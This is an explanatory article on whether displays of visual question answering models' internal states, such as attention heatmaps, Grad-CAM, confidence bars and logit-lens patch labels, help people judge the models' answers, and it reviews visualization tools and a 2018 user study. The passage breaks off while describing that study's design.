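# Showing users the internal states of visual question answering models: does it help them judge the answers?

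## What happens inside a visual question answering model, and what it means to judge its answers

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a user might give a model a photograph and ask "How many slices of pizza are there?" or "Is this man crying?" Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA*, and their intended users included visually impaired people and intelligence analysts. They also built a dataset that much later work relies on, with about 205,000 photographs, three questions for each photograph, and ten people's answers to each question.

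The model's answer may be wrong, and users can't tell this from a bare answer such as "four". Since about 2016, researchers have tried to help them by showing the model's internal states, such as which parts of the image had the most weight or the probability it assigned to each answer. To tell whether these displays help, we need to know what the model computes before it answers and what it means for a user to judge that answer well.

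### Choosing an answer from a fixed list

*Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) includes a photograph of a ball with the question "What color is the ball?" and the five answers that the model rated most probable. Its top answer was "red and white", with a probability of 0.33. Two other wordings of the same answer, "white and red" and "red, white", had probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01, while "red" alone had 0.22 and "white" alone had 0.17. Next to the photograph is a heatmap of the model's attention.

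Their model is a good example of the older design. A convolutional neural network, which builds up a description of an image from local patterns, turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of regions and describes each region with a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers. A second network, an LSTM, processes the question word by word and produces a single vector s for the whole question.

Attention then combines the two. For each region i, a small network takes the region's vector φᵢ and the question vector s and computes a score F(s, φᵢ). A function called softmax turns the 196 scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

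αᵢ = exp F(s, φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp F(s, φⱼ)

The model uses these weights to average the region vectors, x = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ. If attention were spread evenly, each region would have a weight of about 0.005, so a region with a weight of 0.2 counts roughly forty times as much as it would under even attention. An attention map shows the α values laid over the image. Kazemi and Elqursh's model computes two sets of weights for each question, so even this small model has two maps.

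Finally, a classifier uses the averaged image vectors and the question vector to assign a probability to each of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data, and the model outputs the most probable one. The list covers 92% of the answers in the validation data, and the model cannot produce anything outside it. Agrawal and colleagues had used a list of 1,000, and *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) gives 1,000 to around 3,000 as the usual range.

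Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, added a second kind of attention, over the words of the question, so their model yields one set of weights for image regions and another for words. In their example, "how many horses are in this image?", the first three words carry essentially the whole meaning. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used this model for an early experiment on whether showing people such weights helps them predict a model's behavior.

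The list of answers can include several wordings of the same answer, which splits its probability. For the ball, "red and white", "white and red" and "red, white" add up to 0.53, but a user who sees only the top answer sees 0.33. Scoring also depends on exact wording. Under the rule of Agrawal and colleagues, an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave exactly that answer, and a third of a mark if only one did. They note that "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct answers to one question. Some of a model's official errors are therefore answers that a sensible user would accept, and any experiment that marks users against these labels would mark them wrong for accepting those answers.

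### Generating an answer as text

Current systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together and answer in free text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. A VLM turns the image into tokens as well. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 image tokens.

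*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects the parts in the simplest way. A vision encoder (a network already trained on images) computes a vector for each patch, and one matrix multiplication converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors. Qwen3-VL, an openly available model from the Qwen Team, has the same three parts, but its connector merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model also feeds features from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family mostly follows the same pattern, with a limit on image tokens that can be set to one of five values from 70 to 1,120. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and projects patches of 48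 × 48 pixels directly into the language model.

The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the standard formula for text, which for a VLM also depends on the image:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (262,000 tokens in Gemma 4), picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The model isn't restricted to a fixed list of answers.

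This changes what can be displayed. Suppose a VLM gives "red" a probability of 0.6, then "and" 0.95, then "white" 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.51, and it shrinks with every added word, even a harmless one. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities for free-form answers, which would be 0.80 here. Both numbers apply only to this wording, so "white and red" would have its own probability, as it did in the older model.

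A VLM also produces many attention maps, because it computes attention weights in every layer of its language model, in several parallel units per layer called heads, and again for each token it generates. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models that Mann and colleagues study, has 32 layers. They average over heads and answer tokens to get one map per layer, though someone else could reasonably average differently. Showing a user a single attention map therefore means choosing among many. Each patch token also carries some information about the wider scene because, as Vo explains, a patch-based encoder lets the patches exchange information before the language model receives them.

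### What there is to show, and what is only more output

An internal state is any quantity the model computes while producing its answer. Researchers have shown users, or could show them, four main kinds.

Attention weights are the most familiar internal state shown to users. Gradient-based maps look much the same on screen but are calculated differently, by working backwards from the chosen answer to find the image regions whose features most affect that answer's score. Grad-CAM is the best-known of these methods, and it works even for a model without attention weights. The answer probability distribution can appear as a single confidence figure or as bars for the top few answers.

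Nobody can make sense of hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, by eye. To use one, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and estimates some property, such as whether the answer is correct. The user would see this estimate instead of the vector.

A VLM's written explanation is not an internal state. If the model adds "because I can see red and white stripes", it has generated more tokens by the same process that produced the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL can also generate a reasoning trace before they answer, and this trace helps produce the answer because every later token depends on the earlier ones. But the trace is still text, and under the formula above it need not mention everything that affected the answer.

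### Measuring how well people judge

The most direct test is failure prediction, in which a participant sees an image and a question and guesses whether the model will answer correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues hide the model's answer because a sighted person who can see both the ball and the answer "red and white" can check whether it is right. With the answer hidden, the participant has to rely on some idea of what the model can and cannot do, which researchers call a mental model.

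Answer prediction requires more of participants, who must guess the model's exact answer, even when it is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who call this "knowledge prediction", mention that their model, when asked for the colour of a small object such as a soda can, may give the dominant colour of the whole scene. Participants who have noticed this will predict "green" for a red can on a lawn, while others may still expect a wrong answer but are unlikely to guess which one.

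Scores on either task mean little without a baseline. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A participant in a failure-prediction task who says "right" every time, without looking at anything, is correct 70% of the time. Normalised accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the participant's accuracy on the 70 questions the model got right with their accuracy on the 30 it got wrong.

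| Participant's behaviour (invented) | Accuracy on the 70 right answers | Accuracy on the 30 wrong answers | Plain accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Always says "wrong" | 0% | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| Says "right" at random, 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% | 50% |
| Recognises 56 right answers and 18 wrong ones | 80% | 60% | 74% | 70% |

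The participant in the last row has real skill at judging answers, but scores only 4 points higher in plain accuracy than someone who accepts every answer (74% against 70%). In normalised accuracy, the gap is 20 points. Plain accuracy also depends on how often the model is right, so someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%.

Outside the laboratory, users have to accept or reject an answer, which goes beyond predicting whether it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If participants acted on their predictions, the one who always says "right" would over-rely on all 30 wrong answers and never under-rely, while the one in the last row would over-rely on 12 wrong answers and under-rely on 14 correct ones. Whether that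 is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Some experiments let people answer first, then show them the AI system's answer and record how often they switch to it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this "switch fraction" among the common measures of reliance. A display could raise the switch fraction even when the system's answers are wrong, so researchers have to count switches to correct and incorrect answers separately to tell whether the display helps people judge them.

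A user's trust is calibrated if, when they feel 80% sure of a set of answers, about 80% of those answers are correct. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the user can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the invented example, a user who felt 70% sure of every answer would be perfectly calibrated but would have no idea which 30 to reject.

### Faithful, plausible and helpful

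People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of three things, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if it convinces people, and useful if it helps someone decide whether the output is correct. Usefulness matters most for judging answers, and from here on "helpful" means useful in this sense.

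The difference between plausibility and faithfulness is easiest to see in written explanations. "The ball has red and white stripes" may be an excellent argument for "red and white" even if the model based its answer on the word "ball" and the frequency of answers in its training data. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with written explanations in vision-language tasks, emphasizes this difference between a sound argument for the answer and an accurate account of the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human explanations learns mainly to produce plausible explanations, which are not guaranteed to be faithful.

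The weights shown in an attention map are part of the model's computation, but whether the bright regions are the reason for the answer needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test for text that also applies to images, which is to remove the parts marked as important and check whether the output changes. They argue that users' opinions should play no part in such a test, since people can judge only whether an explanation looks convincing.

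Measuring helpfulness does require users, and an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains decisions about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, but users would still judge the outputs better with them, because only the wrong outputs would come with silly-looking explanations.

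Likewise, a heatmap in VQA helps users judge answers only if it looks different for right and wrong ones. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) applies this condition to maps of likely error, which count as helpful when they mark irrelevant regions for a correct answer and relevant regions for a wrong one. An attention map would need the reverse pattern. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user accepts an answer whenever the map highlights the object the question asks about. If that happens for 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the user's normalised accuracy is 75%, the average of the 90% of right answers accepted and the 60% of wrong answers rejected. If it happens for 90% of both, normalised accuracy is 50%, even if the maps look convincing.

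A faithful map can still mislead the user. A model may base its answer entirely on the pixels of the ball but confuse orange with red. The map then correctly highlights the ball, and the user accepts the wrong colour.

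## How internal states are drawn on screen

Users see a model's attention weights or hidden vectors only as a picture drawn by software. The software's designer decides which numbers to use, how to combine them and how to colour the result. Two designers can produce quite different maps from the same model, image and question, so an experiment on "attention" tests only one particular way of drawing it.

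### Attention over a grid

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) designed the displays in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* for people with little knowledge of AI. One of their two models works much like Kazemi and Elqursh's and uses the same 14 × 14 grid. Each region covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

Softmax widens the gaps between region scores when it turns them into weights. Four regions with hypothetical scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, so a lead of two points becomes a sevenfold difference in weight.

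The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Plain squares would look like a coarse mosaic, and a common remedy is bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the four nearest region weights. For a point that lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between four region centres, the value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)w₁ + a(1 − b)w₂ + (1 − a)b w₃ + ab w₄

where w₁ and w₂ are the upper two weights and w₃ and w₄ the lower two. Halfway between weights of 0.20 and 0.04, the display shows 0.12, although the model never computed a weight for that point. The smooth edges of a heatmap can suggest that the model traced the outline of a ball when it only had high weights for a few squares.

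The colour scale can also mislead users. If the software always paints each map's highest weight red and its lowest blue, a map that peaks at 0.2 and a nearly flat map that peaks at 0.006, barely above even attention, will both have a bright red spot. The user can't see that the flat map means very little. A fixed colour scale would show the difference, but many maps would then look dim.

Alipour and colleagues' grid model passes the output of its attention layer through further convolutions to produce the 14 × 14 map, so the picture doesn't show the attention weights directly.

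### Attention over objects

Many later VQA models use objects instead of grid squares, or use both. A separate object detector network draws boxes around the objects it finds, often up to 36, and the VQA model computes an attention weight for each box. A display can highlight a whole box and add the detector's label, such as "knife", which is easier to read than a blob that covers half a knife and part of the table. Some displays also draw the relations between objects as a graph.

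The drawback is that the display can only highlight objects the detector finds. If the detector misses the knife, the knife gets no box, however important it is to the question. Boxes also overlap, so when the box around a woman is bright, the user may not know whether the weight belongs to her, her shirt or the object in her hand.

The other model that Alipour and colleagues tested takes both a 7 × 7 grid and features of detected objects as input. Users still saw a grid map, but it covered broader areas around the objects and looked smoother than the older model's map. Part of the smoothness came from averaging twelve sets of attention weights into one, but a user might take it as a sign of a more sensible model.

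### Grad-CAM

The older models compute attention before they choose an answer, so the attention map for "red" is the same as the map for "white", even though the map is supposed to explain the answer. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the answer instead.

A convolutional network describes each region with a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a feature channel. Let Aₖᵢ be the value of channel k in region i, and let y be the score of the chosen answer before softmax. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ measures how fast the score would rise if that value went up slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all Z regions to get a weight for the channel:

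wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

It then adds up the weighted channels in each region and keeps only the positive part:

Lᵢ = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖᵢ)

Suppose a model has two channels, one that responds to red surfaces and one that responds to grass. For the answer "red", the average gradient is 0.5 for the red channel and −0.4 for the grass channel.

| Region (invented) | Red channel | Grass channel | Weighted sum | Value on the map |
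|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ball | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Edge of the ball | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lawn, left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Lawn, right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The ball lights up and the lawn stays dark. For the answer "green", the weights would probably have the opposite signs and the lawn would light up, so a user could compare the maps for two rival answers. But the red channel has the same weight everywhere, so a red car in the background would also light up, even if the answer hardly depended on it. The method also drops negative values, so the user can't distinguish regions that counted against the answer from regions that didn't matter.

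Grad-CAM also needs access to the model's gradients, which some software doesn't provide. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit for extracting hidden vectors from current VLMs and training probes on them. Grad-CAM doesn't work with VLM-Lens because of how the toolkit runs models and stores the results. Where gradients are available, Grad-CAM can be applied to any score. Applying it to the output of a network trained to predict failure produces a map of likely error.

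### Confidence bars and entropy

Probabilities are easier to draw. All of Alipour and colleagues' participants, including those who saw no attention map, saw the model's five most probable answers with the probability of each. They also saw a single value called Shannon's confidence, after Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability. For a list of 3,000 answers, it reaches its maximum of 11.6 bits when all are equally likely. Entropy also reflects how probability is spread among the other answers, which the top answer's bar doesn't show. If "red" and "white" each have a probability of 0.5, entropy is 1 bit. If "red" has 0.5 and eight other answers share the rest equally, it is 2.5 bits.

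Converting entropy into a confidence figure can mislead users. One simple formula is 1 − H/log₂ N, where H is the entropy in bits and N is the number of possible answers. With 3,000 answers, the model that is split evenly between "red" and "white" would get a confidence of 91%. That figure correctly reflects how far the model has narrowed down the 3,000 options, but a user would surely read it as a 91% chance that the answer is right.

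Entropy also counts different wordings as different answers. Merging the three red-and-white answers for Kazemi and Elqursh's ball would lower the entropy by about 0.56 bits, although nothing in the model would change. With a VLM, a designer also has to choose one token of the answer, or combine several, before drawing any bars.

### Choosing one picture out of thousands of weights

Transformers, the type of network behind all current VLMs and many VQA models since about 2019, make the choice of attention map much harder. The model in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* is a small one, with 4 layers of 12 attention heads. Its input consists of 115 tokens: 30 for the words of the question, 36 for objects and 49 for the cells of a 7 × 7 grid. In every head, each token has an attention weight for every token, which makes

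4 × 12 × 115 × 115 = 634,800 weights

for a single question. The map on screen has 49 values.

To get from one to the other, the software takes the weights W of one head and averages what all 115 tokens give to grid cell j:

Aⱼ = (1/115) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

This produces 48 maps, one per head. According to the same paper, the usual practice is to pick layers and heads by looking at the results. Its own standard map averages all the heads of the last layer, which leaves out the other three layers. The map also leaves out all attention to words and detected objects. If 80% of the attention went to those, the user would see only the remaining 20%, scaled up to full brightness. The average also includes the empty positions that fill a short question up to 30 words.

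Someone else could use a single head, a different layer or any mixture. There are about 281 trillion ways to choose which of the 48 heads to average. Picking by eye is a particular problem because people prefer maps that look sensible, whether or not the chosen heads had much to do with the answer. The paper also tries an automatic rule that at least selects for the property users need, by picking the head whose maps differ most between right and wrong answers on a separate set of questions.

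LLaVA-1.5-7B, a current model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all (*Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, 2026). In the data that *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) analyses, inputs average 650 tokens, 576 of them for image regions. At that length, LLaVA has about 666,000 attention weights for a single token of the answer, more than the smaller model has for a whole question.

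Researchers have looked for rules to pick out the heads that matter. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) selects "visual heads", which give a high share of their attention to the image and have low entropy in how that attention is spread across it. It tests this rule, which needs no human labels, on five models with 1,500 examples from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. However, a head with low entropy has a tidy map by definition, which doesn't show that the head influenced the answer.

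Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. Using 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", they blocked attention in LLaVA 1.5 between an object's patches (and their immediate neighbours) and the position where the model produces its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 made no difference. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. For questions like these, a map of early attention from the answer position to the object would show weights that the model doesn't need. Yet *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* finds that attention to image tokens is high in the early layers and declines towards the middle ones, so a designer who looked for strong attention to the image might choose the early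 layers.

Averaging attention over all heads avoids having to choose among them, but the averaged map can highlight irrelevant parts of the image. In an example from *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024), the model is asked "What is the color of the dog?" and its averaged attention is higher on a pillow than on the dog. The paper's tool shows a second map beside the first, which scores each of the 24 × 24 patches by how much it increases the log probability of the answer. This one example doesn't establish how often the two maps disagree, but a user who saw only the averaged map might notice the emphasis on the pillow and reject a correct answer.

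### Labelling patches with words

Attention maps and Grad-CAM highlight regions of an image but don't show what the model represents in those regions. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, provides some of that information.

A language model ends with a matrix, W_U, that converts its last hidden vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, use it on image patches. If hₗ(kᵢ) is the hidden vector of patch i at layer l, the probabilities over the vocabulary are

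p = softmax(W_U hₗ(kᵢ))

and the most probable token becomes the label of the patch.

In a small example with invented numbers, the hidden vector is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, whose rows in the matrix are (1.5, 0.5) for "dog", (0.2, 1) for "grass" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". Multiplying each row's entries by the matching entries of the hidden vector and adding the results gives logits of 3.5, 1.4 and 1.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.11 (rounded), so the display would write "dog" on the patch.

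Neo and colleagues give an example from LLaVA 1.5, using a photograph of someone in a patterned sweater. In the middle-to-late layers, one patch on the sweater decodes to "diam", which the researchers guess is the start of "diamond". Other sweater patches decode to "swe" and "cross". These labels identify the garment and describe its pattern, which no heatmap could do.

Besides writing a word on each patch, Jiang and colleagues colour each patch by the highest probability that a chosen word reaches in any layer. For "dog", this gives a heatmap of where the model's hidden vectors resemble "dog". They also use the highest value in the image as a measure of whether the object is there, so a low value might signal an error. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) instead uses a table of words, with the patches of a bus along one side and the layers along the other, so that a reader can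 follow how the label develops. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) traces its word maps back to an "emoji logit lens" that labelled patches with emojis.

The labels in a map of words are often poor, which limits a format that would otherwise seem ideal for ordinary users. Neo and colleagues checked 170 photographs with large objects. Even in the best layer for each photograph, only 23.7% of an object's patches decoded to the object's correct name, and in Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. This test is strict, because a label like "diam" counts as a miss. Still, many labels are useless. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports patches that decode to a comma, "a" or "in". Its method removes a component of the hidden vectors that reflects general text structure, after which patches decode to labels such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

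Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that the lens itself causes part of the trouble. The model uses the matrix W_U to predict the next token, so a patch showing the printed word "couch" can decode to "es" or "potato", presumably because "couches" and "couch potato" are common continuations. Their method compares a patch's hidden vector with stored vectors for words in about three million image captions and displays the closest matches in context. For a patch of a church tower, it displays "large tower with **clocks**".

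GPT-5 judged the labels from 15 VLMs. Averaged over all layers, it found a meaningful label for 68% of patches with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. Its judgments agreed reasonably well with human ratings of 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68). Averaging over layers somewhat disadvantages the logit lens, which works best in late layers and reached 60–80% there for some models. The test was also lenient on both methods, because a patch passed if any of its top five labels was meaningful, and a label could pass by describing something elsewhere in the image. Labels need to meet a stricter standard when users see only one word on a patch.

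Newer models may need different treatment. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) state in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that logit-lens heatmaps often work badly for models such as Qwen2.5-VL, but their own measurements are more mixed. When they used the heatmaps to cut out the object named in a phrase, the overlap with the correct outline on one standard dataset was 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 59.4% for the older LLaVA.

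Training Qwen2.5-VL to produce the right word in the right patches raised the overlap to 71.2%, but accuracy on a standard VQA test rose only from 80.5% to 80.9%. A model's maps can therefore become much more convincing while its answers stay about as reliable as before, so a user who judged the model by its maps would overestimate the improvement.

A more basic limit is that in models like LLaVA the labels depend only on the image, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, because the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In one of the paper's examples, patches on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards, and they would do so whether the user asked about the plate's colour or the number of forks. The labels show what information is available in the patches, which the model may or may not use.

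When Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors of an object's patches and their neighbours (about 33 of the 576 patches) with an average vector, LLaVA wrongly answered 87% of the questions it had previously got right. Replacing 40 random patches changed none of the answers. Information about an object therefore sits largely where the object is, as a labelled map implies. But in a photograph of apples, they found numbers in background patches that looked like a count of the apples. Replacing those patches did not change the model's description, so the number was probably a by-product that a user could mistake for the model's count.

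### VisQA

With so many possible pictures, one solution is to let users explore all of them. Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) built such a tool, *VisQA*, for developers of VQA models. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model reasons about the image or exploits regularities in its training data, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about a banana.

The main view shows the whole model, with the question and image on the left and the five most probable answers on the right. Between them, a small coloured rectangle represents each of the model's 136 attention maps. The colour shows the "k-number", the percentage of tokens needed to cover 90% of the attention, so a low value means that a head's attention is sharply focused. With 30 tokens, for example, a row of weights that starts 0.70, 0.15, 0.08 reaches 90% after three tokens and has a k-number of 10. Attention spread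 evenly over all 30 would need 27 tokens, giving a k-number of 90.

Selecting a rectangle opens the full map for that head, with words along one side and detected objects along the other. Pointing at a cell highlights the object's box in the image, and clicking the cell shows only the heads in which that word and object are strongly linked. Users can also type their own questions and "prune" heads, which spreads each pruned head's attention evenly and runs the model again.

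In the knife example, the model is asked "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" and answers "yes" with more than 95% confidence, although the knife is at the bottom. A bias toward the most common answer doesn't explain the error, because "no" is correct for 67% of similar questions. Using VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues saw that the object detector had missed the knife. No attention head linked the word "knife" to the knife in the photo, and one linked the word mostly to fruit.

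The display led them to suspect that poor object detection was a general cause of such errors. To test this, they trained a separate model on objects labelled by people. Its accuracy on difficult questions with rare answers was about 80%, compared with about 20% for the standard model. They then used this model as the starting point for training one that works with ordinary detected objects.

Users can check a model more quickly by asking their own questions and pruning attention heads. One model correctly answers "mirror" to "Is this a mirror or a sofa", but answers "no" when asked whether the image contains a mirror. In the dataset, "mirror" is the right answer to the first question 85% of the time, which suggests that the model had learned the answer rather than detected the mirror. Another model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether an image contains both knives and pizzas. Pruning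 19 heads with strong attention to the word "both" corrected this answer. The same change raised accuracy on the 34 evaluation questions containing "and" from 62% to 76%, or about five more correct answers.

Six specialists who had built deep neural networks but had no part in the project evaluated VisQA. Each session lasted about two hours and began with training. The specialists then examined six questions, balanced between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. Without seeing the model's answer, they judged whether it would be correct, what it would be and whether the model was exploiting a bias. They were right about whether the answer was correct in roughly 75% of cases, about the exact answer in 61% and about bias in 75%.

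The 75% score for correctness is above the 50% expected from guessing, but if every specialist judged every question, it represents only 27 out of 36 judgments, all about the same six questions. Jaunet and colleagues used VisQA to help choose those questions, which may have favoured cases where the tool is informative. Most importantly, nobody did the task without VisQA. Specialists know that these models struggle with rare answers and small objects, so they might have scored well from the image and question alone.

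All six specialists thought the attention heatmap, with its interactive features, was the most useful part of the tool. Four found the statistics about each attention head the least useful because they were hard to understand, and two felt overwhelmed at first. The specialists also wanted to see how much each head influenced the answer, which the tool did not show.

VisQA would be difficult to extend to current VLMs. LLaVA-1.5-7B has more than seven times as many attention heads as the model in the evaluation, and each head's full attention map would have hundreds of rows and columns. Jaunet and colleagues expected the design to run out of screen space with larger models.

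### VL-InterpreT and newer tools

*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows both attention and hidden vectors. It splits attention into four parts: words to words, image to image, words to image and image to words. Users can pick a word and an attention head to see the weights as a heatmap over the image, or pick an image patch to see its links to words. A summary grid has one cell for each head in each layer, coloured by a measure such as average attention between image and text. Users can add their own measures, such as one that finds heads whose attention to a person matches that person's outline in the image.

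The view of hidden vectors uses t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together when it places them on a flat plot. Each layer has its own plot, and each dot is a word or an image patch. In one example, Aflalo and colleagues selected the word "plants" in layer 11. The closest patch among all the loaded examples came from a different photograph and also showed plants. This suggests that the model represents the word and the sight of plants in similar ways, although it doesn't show whether a particular answer about plants is right.

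The evaluation consists of the creators' own case studies. In one, the model called a maroon outfit "white", and the heatmap was brightest on some white feathers. In another, it called some olives yellow, and the heatmap highlighted a yellow vegetable. A user who saw these maps could have spotted both mistakes. But Aflalo and colleagues present just six examples, four with right answers and two with wrong ones, all from one attention head that they had picked out. They don't report how often the map highlights the correct object when the answer is wrong, so the examples don't show whether it would help in general.

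*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to LLaVA and similar VLMs. Users chat with the model about an image, select words in its answer and see the attention for any head and layer. They can also edit the image and ask again. To reduce the dependence on a single head, the tool calculates relevancy maps by passing relevance scores backwards through the layers, from an answer token to the image and the question text. In a third view, the tool searches for a small set of image tokens that would change the answer if the model could not use them. For "yellow" in an answer about a man's shirt, the search starts from the 50 image tokens with the most attention.

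Stan and colleagues took their examples from a set of images known to be hard for such models. LLaVA agreed that the door of a garbage truck was open or that it was closed, depending on how the question about the same image was phrased. In both cases, relevance was higher for the text than for the image. When they recoloured a man's shirt, the model's answer changed to match, and relevance was higher for the image. Higher relevance for the text might therefore warn users that an answer depends mostly on the wording of the question. The paper presents this as a case study and does not report how often the pattern holds or test it with users.

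### From specialists to ordinary users

Case studies by specialists can show that a display contains useful information. In the knife example, someone who knew how the model worked found the cause of the error in the display. Case studies can also expose weak designs. If four of six specialists see little use in the head statistics, there is little point in showing those statistics to the public.

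Cases where specialists use maps to explain known errors can't establish that ordinary users would judge answers better. A specialist studying a known error already knows the answer is wrong and looks for a map that accounts for it, whereas an ordinary user has to use the map to judge whether the answer is right. Specialists can also treat the map as a guess and test it by pruning an attention head or rephrasing the question. Someone who wants to know the colour of a shirt is unlikely to do this.

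*Transformer Explainer* (2024), which presents a tool for teaching beginners how transformers work, describes specialist systems, including ones for VQA, as not intended for non-experts because they often require deep knowledge of machine learning. Displays for ordinary users have therefore been much simpler. Alipour and colleagues showed participants one attention map per question, averaged across heads, with no way to inspect what had been averaged. These users don't have to choose among heads and layers, but they depend entirely on the designer's choice.

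## The 2018 experiment: seeing attention did not help people predict the model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed ordinary people simple displays of this kind and found that the displays did not make them better at predicting what a VQA model would do. They did get better with practice, when they found out after each guess what the model had done. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) had already reported much of the same work at greater length.

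The experiment used a model by Lu and colleagues that attends to both image regions and question words. The researchers introduced it to participants as "Vicki". It chose from 1,000 answers and scored 62.2% on the VQA dataset, where people score 83.3%.

Many of the model's errors follow patterns that a person could learn. It settles on an answer after half the question 49% of the time, often answers "2" to "how many" questions, and tends to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. It also can't reject a question that makes no sense. When asked the colour of the grass in several photographs without any grass, it answered "blue", apparently because blue was the main colour in the scene.

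People who don't know the model expect too much of it. In the 2017 version, 88 crowd workers judged 1,000 image-question pairs after only a brief introduction. They predicted success 75% of the time, but the model was right on only 62% of the pairs. Their predictions were correct in 59.88% of cases, slightly worse than always saying "right". Their normalised accuracy was 54.24%, above the 50% they would have scored by always saying "right". These figures imply that they recognised about 79% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones. They were especially overoptimistic about counting questions.

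### One question, a hundred images

The main experiment used seven common questions, which asked about the type of animal, the type of room, the time of day, the number of people, what people were doing, the colour of an umbrella and whether it was raining. Each question came with 100 images. Each of the 280 workers, from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, was given one question and all 100 of its images, for a total of 28,000 responses. The researchers kept the question constant for each worker so that patterns in the model's answers would be easier to notice.

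The first 50 images were for training and the other 50 for testing. After each training guess, workers with instant feedback saw whether the model had been right or, in answer prediction, the model's answer. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier images. All feedback stopped during the test. Nobody could take part twice, because anything they had learned about the model would carry over.

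The two tasks used different kinds of images. For failure prediction, workers saw images about which somebody had originally asked the question. For answer prediction, the images were random, so a worker might have to predict what umbrella colour the model would give for a photograph without an umbrella. According to earlier work cited in the paper, about 79% of such random question-image pairs don't make sense.

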